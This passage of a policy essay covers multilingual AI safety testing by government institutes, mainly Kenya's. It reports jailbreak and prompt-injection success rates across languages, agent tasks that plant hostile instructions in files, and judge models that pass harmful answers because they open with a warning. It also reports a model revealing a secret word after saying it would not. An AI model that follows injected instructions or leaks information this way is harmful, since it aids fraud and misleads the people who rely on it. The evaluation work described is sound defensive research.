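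The Kenyan testers, whom the network's reports call "Kenya AISI", review models' answers in Swahili and have written a set of fraud tests. The contributor lists suggest that about four people from Kenya worked on each of two joint exercises, compared with twelve from Singapore. Kenya's cabinet set up a standing committee on AI on 30 June 2026, according to CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. Kenya is also drafting a declaration on AI safety with countries that include Australia and the UK, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026). Its safety work focuses particularly on protecting children, which adds a subject to the usual list of frontier dangers, such as pathogens and loss of control.

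Opoku, who founded an index of African AI governance, argues that coordination, not resources, separates Kenya from most of the continent. This convincingly explains how Kenya won its seats, but is less helpful for understanding what Kenya can do with them. The country's AI strategy needs about 152 billion shillings (roughly $1.2 billion) over five years, but the 2026/27 budget has no dedicated allocation for it, according to Capital FM's *Kenya moves to regulate AI but who will call the shots*. Most of the strategy is about infrastructure, data and skills, so testing would get only a small part of the money even if the strategy were fully funded. The International Science Council (2026) found that Kenyan AI research depends mostly on foreign grants and multinational companies.

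Access to models is also a problem. Kenya had no dedicated AI law in early 2026, so its testers rely on developers to grant access voluntarily. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the government signed a declaration on responsible AI and research with the company in September, days after an Anthropic threat report named Kenya. Such cooperation may bring expertise and perhaps models. But Anthropic refused even the British institute access when it released Mythos 5.1, and Kenya has much less bargaining power.

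Eswatini, a country of little more than a million people, is trying to build AI testing capacity through its standards body. On 27 October 2026 the Eswatini Standards Authority and the company AICE Africa launched a centre that plans to set up a laboratory to test AI systems against international standards while allowing for African languages, data and infrastructure. The authority's director, Ncamiso Mhlanga, said standards bodies "must be able to assess" AI. AICE Africa's chief executive, John Kamara, wants African institutions to be able to "evaluate, govern and improve the systems they depend on". allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026) shows that this is still far off, because the centre will first modernise the authority's own operations and train staff, and it will offer certification only if it can develop validated methods and find qualified people.

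A cheaper approach has already produced tests. In March 2026 the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, and the data-science platform Zindi invited people across Africa to try to get unsafe responses from language models. GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* reports that 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attempts, of which 4,216 passed checking and became a public benchmark. Participants wrote prompts in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and five other African languages, according to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*, and some prompts switch between languages in mid-sentence, as many speakers do. Any institute can run these tests on Larch, but Larch's developer can also train on them, so testers would need to keep adding new ones.

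### The same questions in ten languages

The network's joint exercises provide the best evidence on whether it matters who writes and grades a test. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes one that Singapore's institute led in early 2025. Every other member except the United States took part: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

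The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. The institutes translated them with software and native speakers, and Singapore ran the tests. A third model then classified each answer as acceptable if it was relevant and did not aid harm. Native speakers also rated the answers, and their ratings overrode the model's where the two differed.

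Across the languages, people found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were usually a little worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15 percentage points. Some gaps were much larger on jailbreaks. In Japan's own analysis, attempts to insert hostile instructions succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Against the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreak prompts acceptably.

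On privacy, both models did worse in English than in several other languages, by as much as 14 points. French and English differed by only about one point on average. The exercise shows that nobody can infer a model's safety in Kiswahili from its score in English, but it doesn't support a simple rule that safeguards weaken as a language becomes less common online.

This also matters to English speakers. Suppose Larch helps with 5% of dangerous requests in English and 50% in Kiswahili. A criminal in London can use a free program to translate the request into Kiswahili and the answer back into English, so the 5% figure doesn't measure how well the safeguards work, even in Britain.

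The grading produced the clearest evidence that local testers find failures others miss. Japanese reviewers checked one model's answers to 400 prompts and found 81 unacceptable. The judge model had passed 40 of those 81. Without Japanese speakers, the testers would have reported only about half of the failures. In many of these cases, the answer opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the judge model passed it because of the warning.

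Kenya's reviewers found similar problems. One answer began "Samahani, siwezi", which means "Sorry, I can't", but the judge recorded that the model had not refused. In another case, a model wrote that it would not reveal a secret word and then revealed it. Some answers repeated the question or switched to English. Only a Kiswahili speaker would notice most of these problems.

Even a tester who is fluent in a language can judge answers by the wrong place's standards. Canada's institute tested Cantonese as it is written in Hong Kong, but judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to test misuse no longer made sense under Canadian law. The institute translated only about 150 of the 699 prompts and none of the jailbreaks, so the good results for Cantonese come from the easier part of the test.

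The exercise has other weaknesses. Most results come from a single run, a few people did the grading in each language, and both models were well behind the frontier by the time the report appeared. Newer models may have closed some of these gaps.

### Agents in nine languages

A later exercise tested agents, which use tools to complete tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the same nine institutes dropped Cantonese and Malay and added Hindi. Each agent attempted 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent but either led the agent to a file containing hidden hostile instructions or left out information the agent needed to ask for.

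The agents behaved much less safely than the chatbots had. The better agent passed 46% of tasks on average, with a range of about 33% to 57% across languages. The other averaged 23%, with a range of 14% to 35%. English was slightly ahead overall, at about 40%, but only because the better model did well in it. Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern between languages. With 156 tasks and a pass rate near 40%, two languages can differ by about 11 points through chance alone, so many of the gaps may not reflect real differences.

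Two judge models graded the agents, and their grades differed from human graders' on between 15% and 41% of tasks. For most types of task, the disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so an automated test would be least reliable in languages with hundreds of millions of speakers. Telugu and Hindi are Indian languages, and India had no institute in the exercise.

Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, on phishing, impersonation and similar subjects. The testers adapted nearly all the rest from public benchmarks in English. In one task, the agent has to invent a person and apply for a US Social Security number. A fraudster in Kenya is more likely to target M-Pesa, the mobile money service, which has 34 million customers there according to Opoku. A Kiswahili translation of the American task tests whether the agent understands the language, but reveals little about the fraud that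 Kenyans face.

Tests of safeguards, fraud and everyday misuse depend on where the testers live, and they cover much of what most governments want to know. Some other tests don't need local authors. For example, where the testers live doesn't affect whether Larch can complete a 32-step network attack.

### A small group first, or everyone?

The tests are one reason to widen membership. Another is that harm can spread across borders, and one country's protections often don't extend to others. Every country has weakly defended networks of the kind Mythos Preview could attack, but countries with few security specialists will take longer to repair them. Governments also have less reason to enforce rules they didn't help write, and the certification and market-access schemes discussed earlier would need many governments to refuse unapproved models.

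Some critics doubt that more seats in the existing bodies would help much. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* argues that the new institutes look only at frontier models and risks such as biology, hacking and loss of control, and overlook the harm that AI systems already cause in the Global South. "The institutions built to govern AI's future have no tools for AI's present," it concludes. This is too sweeping, since the joint exercises tested for fraud and leaks of personal data. But it is true of most of the institutes' work, and a government worried mainly about an algorithm that decides who gets welfare payments would gain little from a seat in NAAIMES.

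Governments are asking for broader testing. *Governing AI* (IDinsight, 2026) reports that they already use AI to sort patients and advise farmers. Kenya and The Gambia co-hosted an event on evaluation alongside the Global Dialogue's first meeting. Boulbaba Ben Amor of the Emirati company Inception made a related point in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. He wants testers to examine whole products because people use those rather than the bare model.

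Supporters of a small group answer that the danger is urgent and that large bodies are slow. That is a fair point, though small groups can be slow too, and the network took about 20 months to complete its first guidance document with only ten members. The supporters' stronger argument is that an attack method is more likely to leak when more institutes hold it. If each institute has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten institutes and 85% with 190.

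Few countries have frontier developers, but that doesn't justify NAAIMES's membership, because a group chosen on that basis would include both the United States and China, and China isn't a member. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) warns that if the summits relied heavily on the network, China and other outsiders might feel excluded and participate less. It recommends set criteria for membership, with regular reviews. If the criteria were published, Brazil or Nigeria would at least know what it had to do to join.

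Both sides are partly right because they are thinking of different tasks. Only a few people need to see how Larch broke into a network, but writing and grading tests of its safeguards takes people from many countries. Someone must also decide how many successful attacks in ten are too many. That is a judgment about acceptable risk, and the countries that would suffer the attacks have as good a claim to make it as the country that sells the model. An agreement could limit details of the break-in to a few people and open the safeguard testing and the decision about risk to more countries.

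### Regional centres, shared results and paid seats

African researchers have proposed a way to share the cost. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) calls for a continental institute that would do research and testing, train people and represent African priorities abroad. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* puts the average budget of the new institutes at $10 million a year. Split equally among the African Union's 55 members, that comes to about $180,000 each, too little for any country to build something useful alone. The members would still have to agree on a host and on which of the continent's roughly 2,000 languages to test first.

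Sharing results costs less. The Paris signatories want evaluation results to be more "accessible to countries across different regions". Qiao and colleagues also want evaluation tools, standard methods and case studies that more countries can use over the long term. The public repository planned in Paris would help Sierra Leone's government find out what others had learned about Larch. It would show how Larch behaves in Krio, the language most Sierra Leoneans speak, only if somebody had tested that.

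Poorer institutes can also choose their tests carefully. AISI reports that the French institute, in a paper for the network, advises evaluators with limited resources to start from the decision their work will inform and to run light tests before expensive ones. Kenya has little reason to repeat a British cyber test that uses 100 million tokens per attempt, but both countries would learn something new from a few hundred well-written Kiswahili prompts.

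Developing countries also need specialists who can regularly attend the ISO committee and the network. Employing two full-time specialists in each of 30 countries, at $80,000 a person, would cost $4.8 million a year, less than half the American centre's budget. That would not cover computing power. The money should come from a fee on all frontier developers, like the one suggested earlier for testing, because specialists funded by a single developer would have the same conflict of interest as an evaluator it had hired.

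### Could testing keep models out of poorer countries?

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, writes in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that for the Global South AI safety "is closely tied to inclusion, safety and institutional readiness". He adds that responsible openness of models and fair access to computing power and data are also essential. These remarks reflect a common worry that safety rules written in rich countries will make AI more expensive in poor countries or delay its arrival there. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* likewise argues that rich countries raise the costs of compliance and participation for others by setting the standards first.

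Whether testing delays access depends mostly on how many times a developer has to test. One 30-day test before a worldwide launch would delay access equally in Kenya and Germany, while separate national tests would delay some countries more than others. If a small country demands its own limited audit, which could cost $600,000, and Larch's developer expects to earn $400,000 a year there, the developer will skip that country. If 30 countries accept a single audit, the cost per country is $20,000, and the small country gets the model too. Medicines offer a precedent, since many poorer countries rely on the World Health Organization's assessments when deciding which drugs to approve.

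Poorer countries have already lost access to frontier models, though not because of a testing rule. In June 2026, US government interventions took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline everywhere and delayed wider access to GPT-5.6. Agreed tests with published limits would give other governments some warning of such decisions and grounds to contest them, but would not stop the US from acting alone.

A restricted release, like that of Mythos Preview, can also widen the gap in security. Banks and power companies not selected as partners have to wait for access, and they will often have the fewest people to repair their software. A testing agreement could require developers that restrict a dangerous model to offer defenders in every member country access to it, or at least to the list of flaws it finds.

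Developers in poorer countries would avoid most of the direct costs. A Nairobi start-up that adapts an existing model for farmers earns far less than the $500 million in revenue at which California's main duties begin. But a hospital might require a test certificate that would cost the start-up a large share of its revenue. Rules that let companies reuse test evidence about the underlying model would remove much of that burden. The start-up probably also depends on open-weight models, so strict testing before those models are released could leave it with an older or weaker one.

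The texts acknowledge these worries but do little about them. The September Call's signatories want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and the Paris signatories want advanced AI to be "widely available to all". Neither text commits any money, sets a date or limits how long a developer may keep a tested model out of a country. China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization puts access first, but its plans for common rules are vaguer.
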